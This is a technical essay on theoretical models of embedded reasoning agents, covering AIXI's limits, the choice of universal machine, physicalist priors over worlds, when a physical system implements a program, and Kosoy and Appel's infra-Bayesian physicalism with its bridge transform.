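Bensinger had objected that AIXI can't reason about changes to its own hardware. The specialist replied with a case in which somebody rewires the robot after step 718, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. This is just another computable environment. AIXI records that it sent the left-arm command, sees the right arm move and learns the new rule. The same applies to any computable change to the sensors. The specialist also answered the objection that AIXI can't foresee its own destruction,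 arguing that an end to all input is no different from an endless series of black frames with a fixed reward, which AIXI can represent.

The answer about rewiring seems right, and it applies to more cases than Bensinger allowed. A program can represent even damage to the chip that computes AIXI's choices, as a step after which the percepts stop depending on AIXI's commands. But the specialist's standard of success concerns only observations, so it leaves out lamp B.

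### The choice of machine

The definition of M doesn't specify which universal machine to use. Rathmanner and Hutter note that any string, however complex, has a description length of 1 on some universal machine. They want to exclude such machines by requiring a "natural" one, which has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but they concede that there is no agreed reference machine.

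The usual defence is that the choice of machine matters less as data arrive. If one machine can imitate another with a 200-bit interpreter, switching between them adds at most about 139 to the bound on total error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine. Sterkenburg is less reassured, because given any particular sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign it can be arbitrary. For any two Solomonoff predictors, there are also infinite sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. These sequences must be uncomputable, because both predictors converge to the truth on computable ones.

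An agent that acts may never overcome a bad choice of universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions that some choices of machine produce a "dogmatic" prior. An agent with such a prior can be so confident that departing from one fixed policy leads to disaster that it never does so, and therefore never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

Sterkenburg also questions whether the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The convergence theorem requires only dominance: for each rival, M assigns every data sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival assigns it. Many other ways of weighting the hypotheses also achieve dominance, so the theorem doesn't show that the preference for short programs made the predictions good.

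### Uncomputability and a dilemma

No program can compute M exactly, but one can approximate it from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(-ℓ) whenever one prints x. A short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x later, so nobody can tell how close the estimate is. M's predictions are even harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such quantities, so although the estimates can converge, a later one may be worse than an earlier one.

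An argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no universal predictor can be computable. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave 1/2 or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better on it than guessing. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, as a universal predictor must.

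Two defences of M as an objective foundation for learning conflict with each other. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by saying that all versions of M converge, and the objection that nobody can compute M by saying that people can approximate it. Each computable approximation gives probability zero to its own Putnam sequence, but another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. Two approximations that differ in this way are not guaranteed to converge, and shared evidence can even drive them towards complete disagreement. The designer could allow only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences, but this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which M was supposed to avoid.

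It is hard to see how a physical machine could have M as its prior if none of its behaviour could follow M exactly, though a defender might say that the approximations are only tools for calculating and that M is still the real prior. For a designer, the choice of universal machine and the method of approximation are both real assumptions, and data may never correct them.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error an approximation can add. They considered a predictor whose expected log loss over the whole stream, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η bits. The extra squared error, averaged the same way, is at most a constant multiple of η, but in a single environment μ it can be of the order of η × 2^K(μ).

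Their proof uses a beginning to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability, say 2^(-30). Suppose the approximation is perfect except that, after this beginning, it guesses at random for a while. Each random guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the beginning is so rare that more than a million such guesses add only 0.001 bits to the average loss. But in an environment that always starts this way, the approximation makes all of those guesses, and its total squared error exceeds 500,000. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models trained to predict the next symbol can do very well on benchmarks but badly in rare situations.

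### Joint AIXI

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as external inputs, so its hypotheses don't have to explain its actions. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to change this. Their joint AIXI applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, then plans with the resulting conditional probabilities of percepts. This comes closer to treating the agent as part of the world, but the hypotheses are still only about the history.

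In joint AIXI, unlike in ordinary AIXI, the agent's own actions count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose one hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pressing the red button and another assigns 0.1. When the agent presses it, the odds shift by a factor of nine towards the first hypothesis before any percept arrives.

This change can prevent the agent from learning a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. Hutter (2009) had already raised the underlying question in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, asking whether Solomonoff induction would learn a simple pattern in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that M can fail to learn this pattern, because for some choices of the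 odd-numbered bits the probability it assigns to the correct copy doesn't converge to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter treat the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the full sequence of correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same percepts stays above a fixed positive number, because the rule "return the action" is one of its hypotheses and the actions don't affect that hypothesis's weight.

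The failure comes from programs that stop printing. Suppose the toy machine also had a six-bit program that printed 0, 1, 0, 1 and then stopped. After those four readings, the weights of Alternator, Simulator and the new program would be in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. The next symbol would be 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 0, and the remaining 1/6 would go to neither. An adversary can push this missing share arbitrarily close to 1. It fixes a number n and computes rising estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for the current string followed by one of the two bits exceeds 2^(-n), the adversary appends the other bit. Each step rules out at least 2^(-n) of the remaining probability, so the process must end. It ends with a string whose two continuations together have a probability of at most 2^(1-n). The string itself is much more probable, because a short program containing n can carry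 out the same procedure, print the string and stop.

Normalisation removes the missing share by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, so 5/6 in the toy example becomes 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalised M learns to predict certain bits whenever a computable rule always gives their correct values, however disorderly the other bits are. This surprised them because they knew of no other result about M's predictions that depended on normalisation. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalised joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes. Nobody has proved the same for environments that involve chance, such as one that returns the agent's action nine times out of ten.

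The proof of failure depends on an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen by an adversary. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence, so its performance when it chooses its own actions is unknown. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, and so its own behaviour is outside its hypothesis space. The same problem arises with other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI isn't among the first one's hypotheses.

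Researchers at MIRI removed this mismatch by giving every hypothesis access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the device. The agent then belongs to the same class as its environments and can learn about its own actions without treating them as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

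## A prior over physical worlds: the steps and the obstacles

Unlike the priors of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a physicalist prior assigns probability to worlds, then works out what the agent would observe in each one. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. Choose a formal language for describing possible worlds.
2. Give each world a weight that halves with every extra bit in the description of its laws and initial state.
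3. Keep only the worlds that contain the agent.
4. Attach an observation map to each world, lower the weight again for the length of the map, and update on the agent's data.

Researchers have found a serious obstacle at every step. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) listed the task as an open technical problem under the name "naturalized induction", Bensinger's term for it.

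### Soares's three questions

The three questions that Soares left open have clear answers in Solomonoff's problem, where the predictor is outside its environment, but they become hard when the agent is part of the world.

| Question | Answer for a predictor outside the world | Difficulty for an agent inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Which environments could it face? | Every program that prints a stream | Almost no program contains the agent, and perhaps none describes reality |
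| What is its score in each one? | The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the bits that appeared | The agent can change what it will observe |
| What distribution weights the scores? | 2 to the minus program length | "Possible realities" may have no obvious measure of simplicity |

The scoring problem is that a robot can improve its score while learning less about the world. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to each correct bit from its camera, it loses about 0.15 bits of score on each one, or 152 over a thousand. If it puts the cap on the lens, it can predict an endless run of zeros and lose almost nothing. A robot that builds a second camera has more to predict and may well score worse. A designer can write down a prior without solving the scoring problem, but can't then show that one prior makes a better learner than another.

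### A language for worlds

The most familiar way to describe a world is as a program that makes a Turing machine write out the world's history on a tape. Another is as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based on the states of their neighbours. Some cellular automata can simulate any Turing machine, and Turing machines can simulate any cellular automaton with a computable rule, so translating a world from one language to the other adds at most a fixed number of bits to its description.

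As with the choice of universal machine, this matters less for predictions as data arrive, but it may always matter for things the agent can't observe. The two lamp worlds took 10 and 12 bits, which made world 1 four times as probable as world 2. If they took 13 and 11 bits in another language, world 2 would be four times as probable, and no sensor reading would change that.

The language might also leave out the real world, which would then have zero probability whatever the evidence. Soares notes that the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but that reality also looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries. A machine meant to surpass its programmers' scientific knowledge shouldn't depend on current physics being right.

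Richer mathematics can define worlds that no program can simulate, but the agent then has no general method for calculating what it would observe in them. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that strings of bits can describe even continuous space. Suppose the world consists of tiny balls moving through space. One can list all the points in space and time with rational coordinates and write 1 for each point inside a ball and 0 for every other. The resulting infinite string describes the world exactly.

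An infinite string can be uncomputable, and Hutter assumes that the world's string is computable. If that assumption is wrong, a reasoner can still use an approximate program and keep a list of corrections. This may preserve most of its predictions, but none of its hypotheses will describe the world it lives in. A change of language also causes trouble for an agent whose goals are about atoms or lamps, because the agent has to identify them again in the new description.

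### Weighing laws and initial states

Hutter roughly estimated that a program simulating present physics (the Standard Model and gravity) would take ten pages, or 20,000 characters, which is 160,000 bits. The shortest such program might be only a tenth as long. It would be hopelessly slow, but the prior penalizes only length.

The program also needs an initial state, such as the state of the universe at the big bang. If the laws involve chance, the agent needs extra bits to record what actually happened. For a hypothesis that gives the data a probability P, Hutter adds −log₂ P bits to its length. For example, if a string consists of the binary digits of pi, the hypothesis of a fair coin has a short description but needs another bit for every digit. A program that computes pi needs no extra bits. If that program is 100 bits longer than the description of the coin, the two hypotheses have the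 same total length after 100 digits, and the pi hypothesis is shorter from then on.

### Which worlds contain the agent?

The designer needs to define what it is for a world to contain, or "embed", a given program, because a world doesn't specify which part of it is the agent. Soares describes a game whose outcome depends on more than the agent's actions. A box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. The agent could break the box open and take all ten, but only after a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. AIXI's hypotheses receive only its actions, so they can't represent heat that depends on how the agent computed those actions.

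A natural first definition is that an object runs a program if we can match the object's physical states with the program's states so that both go through the same sequence. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that on a definition like this, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them). In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out the argument using a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B.

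The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam takes the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 and lets A stand for every state the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for every state in the other three. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any sequence, so the rock would also count as running the robot's software.

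Chalmers replies that an implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't arise. The rock would have to move from any state that counts as A to one that counts as B, however it had got into the first state. But a knock at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state that Putnam's matching doesn't cover. A program also has rules for states it doesn't enter on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules. Putnam has matched only one run of the program, which Chalmers calls a trace.

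This reply excludes the rock's accidental sequence of states, but Chalmers found that very simple objects can still pass the test. Suppose an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set is meant to implement a four-state machine, in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate. Successive clock readings stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1 and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Then if the object were in a C state, it would move to a D state. The same construction works for every automaton without inputs.

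Adding inputs makes the test harder to pass, but a system can still pass it by recording its past inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a device that outputs zero for every input. If the device has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, it also implements a program that checks whether each input is prime and outputs zero either way. Each list of inputs is a distinct physical state, so we can match it with whatever state the prime-checking program would have reached.

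Chalmers's solution is to divide the program's state into components and require a separate physical region for each. The regions must be able to vary independently and still affect one another as the program specifies. The false implementations that survive this test have to copy the whole previous state into every component. With three components, the system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers is reasonably content with the definition because no physically possible system could grow this fast.

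That defence doesn't work for a prior over worlds, because the hypotheses differ in their laws of physics. A Turing machine has an endless tape, so some of the hypothetical worlds are large enough to contain these systems. The definition may also be too strict. Chalmers points out that a computer with virtual memory moves the same variable from one physical location to another, which breaks the rule of one region per component. Many ordinary computers work this way, so a designer who applied the rule literally could exclude the world in which the agent is running.

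The problem has returned in research on neural networks. For a network to count as implementing an algorithm, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that changing part of the network have the effect the algorithm predicts. They report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) about networks that perform a task correctly, are large enough, and lose almost no information between layers. Such a network implements every algorithm for the task if there are no limits on how its states can be matched with the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such matchings in practice, even when they trained other networks to look for them.

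Geiger and colleagues accept these as implementations but doubt that they explain much. They think a matching has to be closer to how the network really works, perhaps by being linear, to help predict behaviour on new inputs. This is a reasonable standard for someone studying a network, but it makes the right definition depend on the purpose, whereas a prior needs a single definition that applies to every possible world.

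Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, proposes looking at how much computation the matching requires. Suppose someone claims a waterfall plays chess. To use it, they would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water and translate the result back into a move. If the translation takes as much computation as playing chess, the waterfall contributes nothing. This is a good reason to reject the matching, but the designer still has to decide how much computation a matching may use.

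### The cost of finding the data

In the last step, the observation map extracts the agent's data from the world. The map is needed because keeping every world in which the data occur somewhere would not work. Hutter shows why with a program that counts upwards in binary and writes the numbers one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Every finite string occurs somewhere in the output, including a complete recording of our universe if such a recording is finite.

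Suppose the counting program takes 50 bits and the agent's record is 1,000 bits long. A rival hypothesis uses 300 bits to describe a world of lamps and walls, and another 100 bits for an observation map that produces exactly this record.

| | Counting world | World of lamps and walls |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and initial state | 50 bits | 300 bits |
| Finding the record | about 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
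| Total | about 1,050 bits | 400 bits |

If we include only the bits needed to specify the laws and initial state, the counting world is 2²⁵⁰ times as probable as its rival. If we also include the bits needed to find the record, the rival is about 2⁶⁵⁰ times as probable as the counting world.

The record is one of the numbers in the count (with a 1 in front if it starts with 0), so its address is about as long as the record, just as the address of *Hamlet* in the digits of pi is about as long as the play. Few records have a much shorter address. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1000-bit records but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ addresses shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one record in 2¹⁰⁰ can have such an address.

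Bayes' rule also explains why it isn't enough to condition on "my data exist somewhere". The agent will have only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, so a hypothesis should divide a probability of 1 among them. In the counting world, all of them exist somewhere, so each would get a probability of 1 and no data could count against the hypothesis. If the agent instead conditions on "my data are at this location", which is true of only one record for each location, the counting hypothesis has to divide its probability among the locations, and a typical record gets only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

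The counting world doesn't help predict the next observation either. Two of its 1,001-bit numbers begin with the record, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. The world also contains a trace of every run of the agent's software, but it fails Chalmers's test, because changing a bit in the middle of a trace wouldn't change the bits that follow. Cosmologists face a related problem with Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance in a large enough universe.

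Hutter therefore adds the two costs together. Let q be a program that generates a world and s a program that extracts the observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the data so far, his rule selects the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s)

A Bayesian version keeps every such pair and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus this total. Hutter illustrates the trade-off with models of the planets. The Sun-centred model has simpler laws than the Earth-centred one but a longer observation map, because the map must convert positions into what an astronomer on Earth would see. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits on the laws than it added to the map.

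The same rule applies to theories that posit many universes. A short program can run every possible program a little at a time, so its output contains every computable world. But the map has to specify which of those worlds the agent is in, and this takes about as many bits as stating that world's laws. The theory is therefore only slightly longer than an ordinary theory of one universe.

Specifying a person's location within our universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that there have been about 3 × 10²² stars, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, far fewer than the 160,000 for the laws.

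These figures leave out the code the map needs to recognise a star, a planet and a person in a description of particles and fields. A map could instead use coordinates, and would need about 350 bits to pick out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe and one sixtieth of a second of its history. It would still have to specify which physical changes there count as a 0 and which as a 1. This part could be long, and Hutter gives no estimate for it.

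### When the map does all the work

Hutter's rule allows s to be any program, which creates another problem. For any world q and map s, we can write a new map that ignores the world it is given, runs q internally and then applies s to the result. Paired with an empty world, this map produces the same observations as the original pair, and the new pair is only a fixed number of bits longer. If the difference is 20 bits, the odds are about a million to one in favour of the original pair, in which the world is outside the map. No observation can change these odds, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions.

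An empty world with a map that produces all the observations is a phenomenalist hypothesis written in physicalist notation. Hutter tentatively suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality. But in another language the extra 20 bits might disappear or belong to the other hypothesis, so the result may reflect the language more than reality.

A designer who wants the prior to favour worlds has to restrict the maps, either by limiting their running time, in the spirit of Aaronson's argument, or by allowing them only to read the state of a small region. The drawback of tight limits is that real sensors do calculate. Many cameras compress an image before sending it, so if the map could only copy physical states, the hypothesis would also have to describe the camera's circuits in detail.

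### A reasoner too small for its own world

Even if all these definitions were settled, the agent would still have to reason about a world larger than itself. Soares shows how this defeats the obvious way of making Solomonoff induction computable, which is to limit the length and running time of the programs.

Suppose a reasoner considers every program of up to 20 bits, about two million programs, and lets each run for up to 1,000 steps per observation. Testing them all can take two billion steps. A program that simulates the world step by step, including the reasoner, needs at least as many steps as the reasoner does. It therefore exceeds the 1,000-step limit, and the reasoner assigns a probability of zero to the world that is running it. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it also increases the number of steps the reasoner needs.

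A faster program might print the same observations without simulating the reasoner. The method would then satisfy a phenomenalist, who needs only the predictions. But for a physicalist, the faster program describes the wrong world, and the right one is still missing from the hypothesis space.

Soares concluded that the agent must be able to reason about worlds it can't simulate. It would need probabilities for mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out, such as what a long program will print. No satisfactory theory of these probabilities existed in 2015. In 2016, *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, gave a computable method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time. This answers part of Soares's concern, though it doesn't specify which worlds contain the agent.

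Reflective oracles have removed the obstacle of self-reference for reasoners with unlimited computing power. Such an oracle takes a program, a history and a number p, and reports whether the program's probability of printing 1 next is above or below p. Self-reference becomes a problem when a program queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite. For example, a program might print 0 if the oracle reports that its probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, and print 1 otherwise. Either fixed answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, so it can give each answer with probability 1/2, and the program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2.

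*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a predictor built this way that belongs to its own hypothesis space and dominates every other member. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) shows that such a predictor can be limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach its answers through successive guesses, but there may be no way to tell when a guess is close enough.

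*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies a similar oracle to "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings. The agent can then consistently predict other agents that are predicting it, provided they all use the same oracle. But each universe is a program that prints a history of actions and percepts, so the hypotheses still don't describe lamp B.

The oracle also doesn't provide a language certain to be able to describe the real world, a test for which worlds contain the agent, or a limit on observation maps. Infra-Bayesian physicalism directly addresses the problem of testing which worlds contain the agent. It uses an operation called the bridge transform, which takes the reasoner's beliefs about physics and mathematics and derives which computations a world is running.

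## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a prior over physics and computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of an agent whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Alexander Appel published it in 2021. A hypothesis might include the claim that a screen will show whatever a certain program outputs. The bridge transform is used to infer from such links which programs the world is running. The agent is also a program, so it can look for itself in a hypothetical world by checking whether its code runs there. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision, describes the theory as a formal version of computationalism, the view that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation anywhere.

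Kosoy told Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the theory is mainly meant to remove the long, messy observation map that has to accompany the laws of physics. Kosoy thinks that agents that predict only their own inputs also make absurd predictions when somebody covers their camera, and can't use theories about their own origins. In the new theory, a hypothesis only has to describe the world, and the agent's source code replaces the map.

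### Sets of probabilities and their worst case

Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on the earlier theory of infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. For each action, the agent finds the highest expected loss (a measure of how bad the outcome is) under any distribution in the set. It then chooses the action for which this maximum is lowest.

Suppose the chance that a coin lands heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. One bet loses 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected loss is between 3 and 6. A second bet loses 5 either way. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the second bet because its worst-case expected loss is 5 rather than 6. A Bayesian who settled on a chance of 0.45 would take the first bet, expecting to lose 4.5. If the infra-Bayesian agent knows nothing about the coin, its set of possible chances contains every value from 0 to 1,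 which is an extreme case of Knightian uncertainty.

The sets are meant for agents that are too small to describe their whole world, which was the last of the obstacles Soares identified. Kosoy's example is a stream in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits don't follow any rule the agent has thought of. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin when only a third of them are ones. Because none of its hypotheses fits the odd bits, it can fail to learn the pattern in the even ones. An infra-Bayesian can have a hypothesis that describes the even bits and allows the odd bits to be anything. This hypothesis is a set of environments, and if the true environment is in it, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case it calculated.

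The formal version uses sets of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than one, as in a semimeasure. Each set contains all mixtures of its members. It also contains every contribution with lower weights than a member, so a calculation can remove some of a member's weight and the result will still be in the set.

### A hypothesis about programs and physics

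One part of a hypothesis concerns a "computational universe", which is a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. A program that multiplies 7 by 9 might output 63 on one list and 42 on another. Only one list is correct, but an agent with limited time can't know which. The lists also give outputs for programs that never finish and so have no true output. This does no harm because the agent will never see evidence against those outputs. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all lists and, for simplicity, assume it is finite.

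The other part concerns the physical state of the universe, which can include its whole history. Each hypothesis has its own set of possible states, Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis, Θ, is a set of contributions that give weights to pairs (γ, φ), where γ is a list of program outputs and φ is a physical state. If the hypothesis links a screen to a program, it gives no weight to any pair in which the screen shows something other than the program's output. Filan asked how much of this a designer has to specify by hand. Kosoy replied that the prior should include hypotheses with all sorts of links and hypotheses with none, and that the agent's evidence would narrow them down.

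### The bridge transform

For each physical state, the bridge transform adds a third item, α, to represent how much of the list of outputs the world depends on. This is the set of lists that fit everything the physical world reflects. If every list in α gives 63 for 7 times 9, the world is running that calculation. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, α could include both a list with 16 and a list with 42 only if nobody had typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If every list in α gives an answer above 50 but the exact number varies, the world is running the calculation only in part.

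The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ over triples (γ, α, φ) that meet two conditions:

1. θ(γ, α, φ) is above zero only if γ is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ is in Θ, where

θₛ(γ′, φ) = Σ θ(γ, α, φ), summed over all γ and α such that s(γ) = γ′ and γ′ is in α

The first condition requires the correct list to be one of those that fit the world. For the second, we replace each list γ with another list s(γ), delete the weight wherever s(γ) isn't in α, and then drop α. The result must be one of the contributions in the original hypothesis. In other words, if the world doesn't depend on the difference between two lists, swapping them must give a contribution the hypothesis already allowed.

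### One program and one lamp

The smallest case has one program that outputs 0 or 1 and one lamp that is lit or dark. The set α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The program is running if α is {0} or {1}, and it isn't running if α is {0, 1}.

Suppose first that the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output but knows that the lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. The hypothesis then gives weight only to the pairs (1, lit) and (0, dark). To check whether the program could fail to be running, we put all the weight on the triple (1, {0, 1}, lit). The function that turns every output into 0 changes this to (0, {0, 1}, lit). Nothing gets deleted, because 0 is in {0, 1}. The result is the pair (0, lit), which the hypothesis rules out, so the triple fails the test.

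The triple (1, {1}, lit) passes. The same function changes it to (0, {1}, lit), and the test deletes this because 0 isn't in {1}. That leaves a contribution with zero weight, which every hypothesis contains. So if the lamp tracks the output, the transform implies that the program is running.

Now suppose that the lamp is lit with probability 1/2 whatever the program outputs. If we put half the weight on (1, {0, 1}, lit) and half on (1, {0, 1}, dark), then changing every output to 0 gives half on (0, lit) and half on (0, dark), which the hypothesis allows. "Not running" therefore passes. But (1, {1}, lit) and (1, {1}, dark), with half the weight each, also pass, so the transform doesn't rule out that the program is running.

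A lamp can also depend only partly on the output. If it is lit with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when the output is 0, the two distributions overlap by 0.3 on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark". The highest probability the transform allows for "not running" is the total overlap, 0.4.

Kosoy informally says that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. This gives a natural answer to Putnam's rock, since nothing forces us to say that the rock runs the robot's software if it would go through the same states whatever the software output. However, whether the states would differ depends on the hypothesis, and two hypotheses with identical physical states can link those states to programs in different ways. The bridge transform therefore identifies which programs a world is running only after the hypothesis has specified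 how that world depends on their outputs.

### Why a single distribution fails

If Θ contains only one ordinary probability distribution (along with the contributions below it), almost every program counts as running. Suppose the lamp is always lit and a Bayesian gives each output a probability of 1/2. For the program not to be running, half the weight must go on (0, {0, 1}, lit) and half on (1, {0, 1}, lit). Turning every output into 0 moves all the weight to (0, lit), but that pair can have a weight of at most 1/2 under the distribution, so the test fails.

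Suppose we instead put half the weight on (0, {0}, lit) and half on (1, {1}, lit). The same function then leaves 1/2 on (0, lit), and the test deletes the rest. This passes, so the program counts as running even though the lamp has nothing to do with the program.

The same thing happens with any number of programs. If α contained a second list as well as the correct one, some function would move weight onto the second list and push it above its fixed probability. Each α can therefore contain only one list, so the world is running every program. The only exceptions are contributions that leave out some of the probability. The problem doesn't arise under Knightian uncertainty, because the set already contains a distribution that puts all the weight on (0, lit).

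Similarly, an agent that is certain 7 times 9 is 63 has no list with another answer, so it must conclude that the world runs the calculation. What the world runs then seems to depend on what the agent knows. One defence is that the agent is part of the world, so if it knows the answer, the world contains a physical record of it.

### From hypotheses to actions

An agent that knows its own source code can use the transform to work out what a hypothesis predicts it will see. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that may be about to see a red room. Its program takes "red room" as input and outputs which hand to raise. The agent compares the world in which the program outputs "left" with the world in which it outputs "right". If the hypothesis implies that these worlds differ physically, then it also implies that the world runs the program on "red room", and so predicts that the agent will see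 a red room.

To evaluate a policy π, which is a rule that gives an action for every history, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and drops the physical states. It then averages the results using the prior's weights. Call the resulting set B. The policy's loss is

Loss(π) = max Σ θ(γ, α) × L(γ, α), over all θ in B that give weight only to pairs consistent with π

L(γ, α) is the loss when γ is the correct list and α is the set of lists that fit the world. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest loss.

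We can apply this to the two-lamp example with a computer in place of lamp B behind the wall. In world 1 the red button makes the computer run a program Q and display its output, and in world 2 the green button does. The agent is completely uncertain about what Q outputs, and its loss is 0 if the world runs Q and 1 if it doesn't. If worlds 1 and 2 have prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the worst-case expected loss is 0.2 for pressing red, 0.8 for pressing green, and 1 for pressing nothing. The agent therefore presses red, even though its sensor would read 1 after either press and couldn't reveal whether Q ran.

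The definition of "consistent with π" excludes copies of the agent that someone might run with false memories. If the policy had to cover what such a copy does, Kosoy argues, the agent could never trust its own memory and so could never learn. The definition therefore applies the policy to a history only if the world also runs the agent on every earlier part of that history and the agent would have taken the actions it remembers. Sleep doesn't break a history, because the sequence of actions and observations continues where it stopped. A similar condition requires that the computer the agent uses for calculations has given it only correct results.

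Kosoy and Appel checked the rule against the ordinary picture, in which an agent exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment. They proved that a selfish agent gets the same loss under both methods if the environment runs the agent only on the history that actually occurs.

### Values about computations

The loss function L depends on which programs are running and what they output, not on physical states. The lists of outputs are the same in every hypothesis, whereas a goal about physical states would need a new translation for each hypothesis, as long and messy as the observation map that Kosoy wanted to remove.

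A selfish agent might want the world to run its own code with an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. A more generous one might want the world to run programs that represent other people, or society as a whole. For an agent that wants paperclips, the designer chooses a model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined. The agent then wants the world to run a simulation of a universe with many paperclips, using that model. An ordinary universe that contains paperclips can count as running this simulation.

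Such an agent doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan compared a quantum universe that simulates a classical one with a classical universe whose computers simulate a quantum one, and Kosoy agreed that the agent couldn't really prefer either. Kosoy thinks that some people will find this objectionable and others liberating, since nobody then has to worry about whether our own universe is a simulation. It is a problem for the designer who wants lamp B lit. The agent can have a goal about a lamp it never sees, but a detailed enough simulation of a lit lamp would satisfy that goal just as well as the lamp.

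The number of copies makes no difference either. Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as a second copy of an AI. Two servers running the AI seem to be two copies, whether they are in different rooms or side by side. It is less clear how many copies there are on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. In Kosoy's theory, the world either runs the agent on a given history or it doesn't. Two copies count separately only if they have different histories, for instance because one sees a red room and the other a green one.

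### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. Under this principle, running more programs can never make things worse for the agent. The principle follows from the substitution test. If a contribution passes the test, it still passes when one of its sets α is replaced with a smaller set that still contains the correct list. This is because the test then deletes at least as much weight as before, so the remaining weight is the same or lower, and Θ contains every contribution with lower weights. A smaller α means that the world is running more programs, so the agent can never rule out that extra programs are running.

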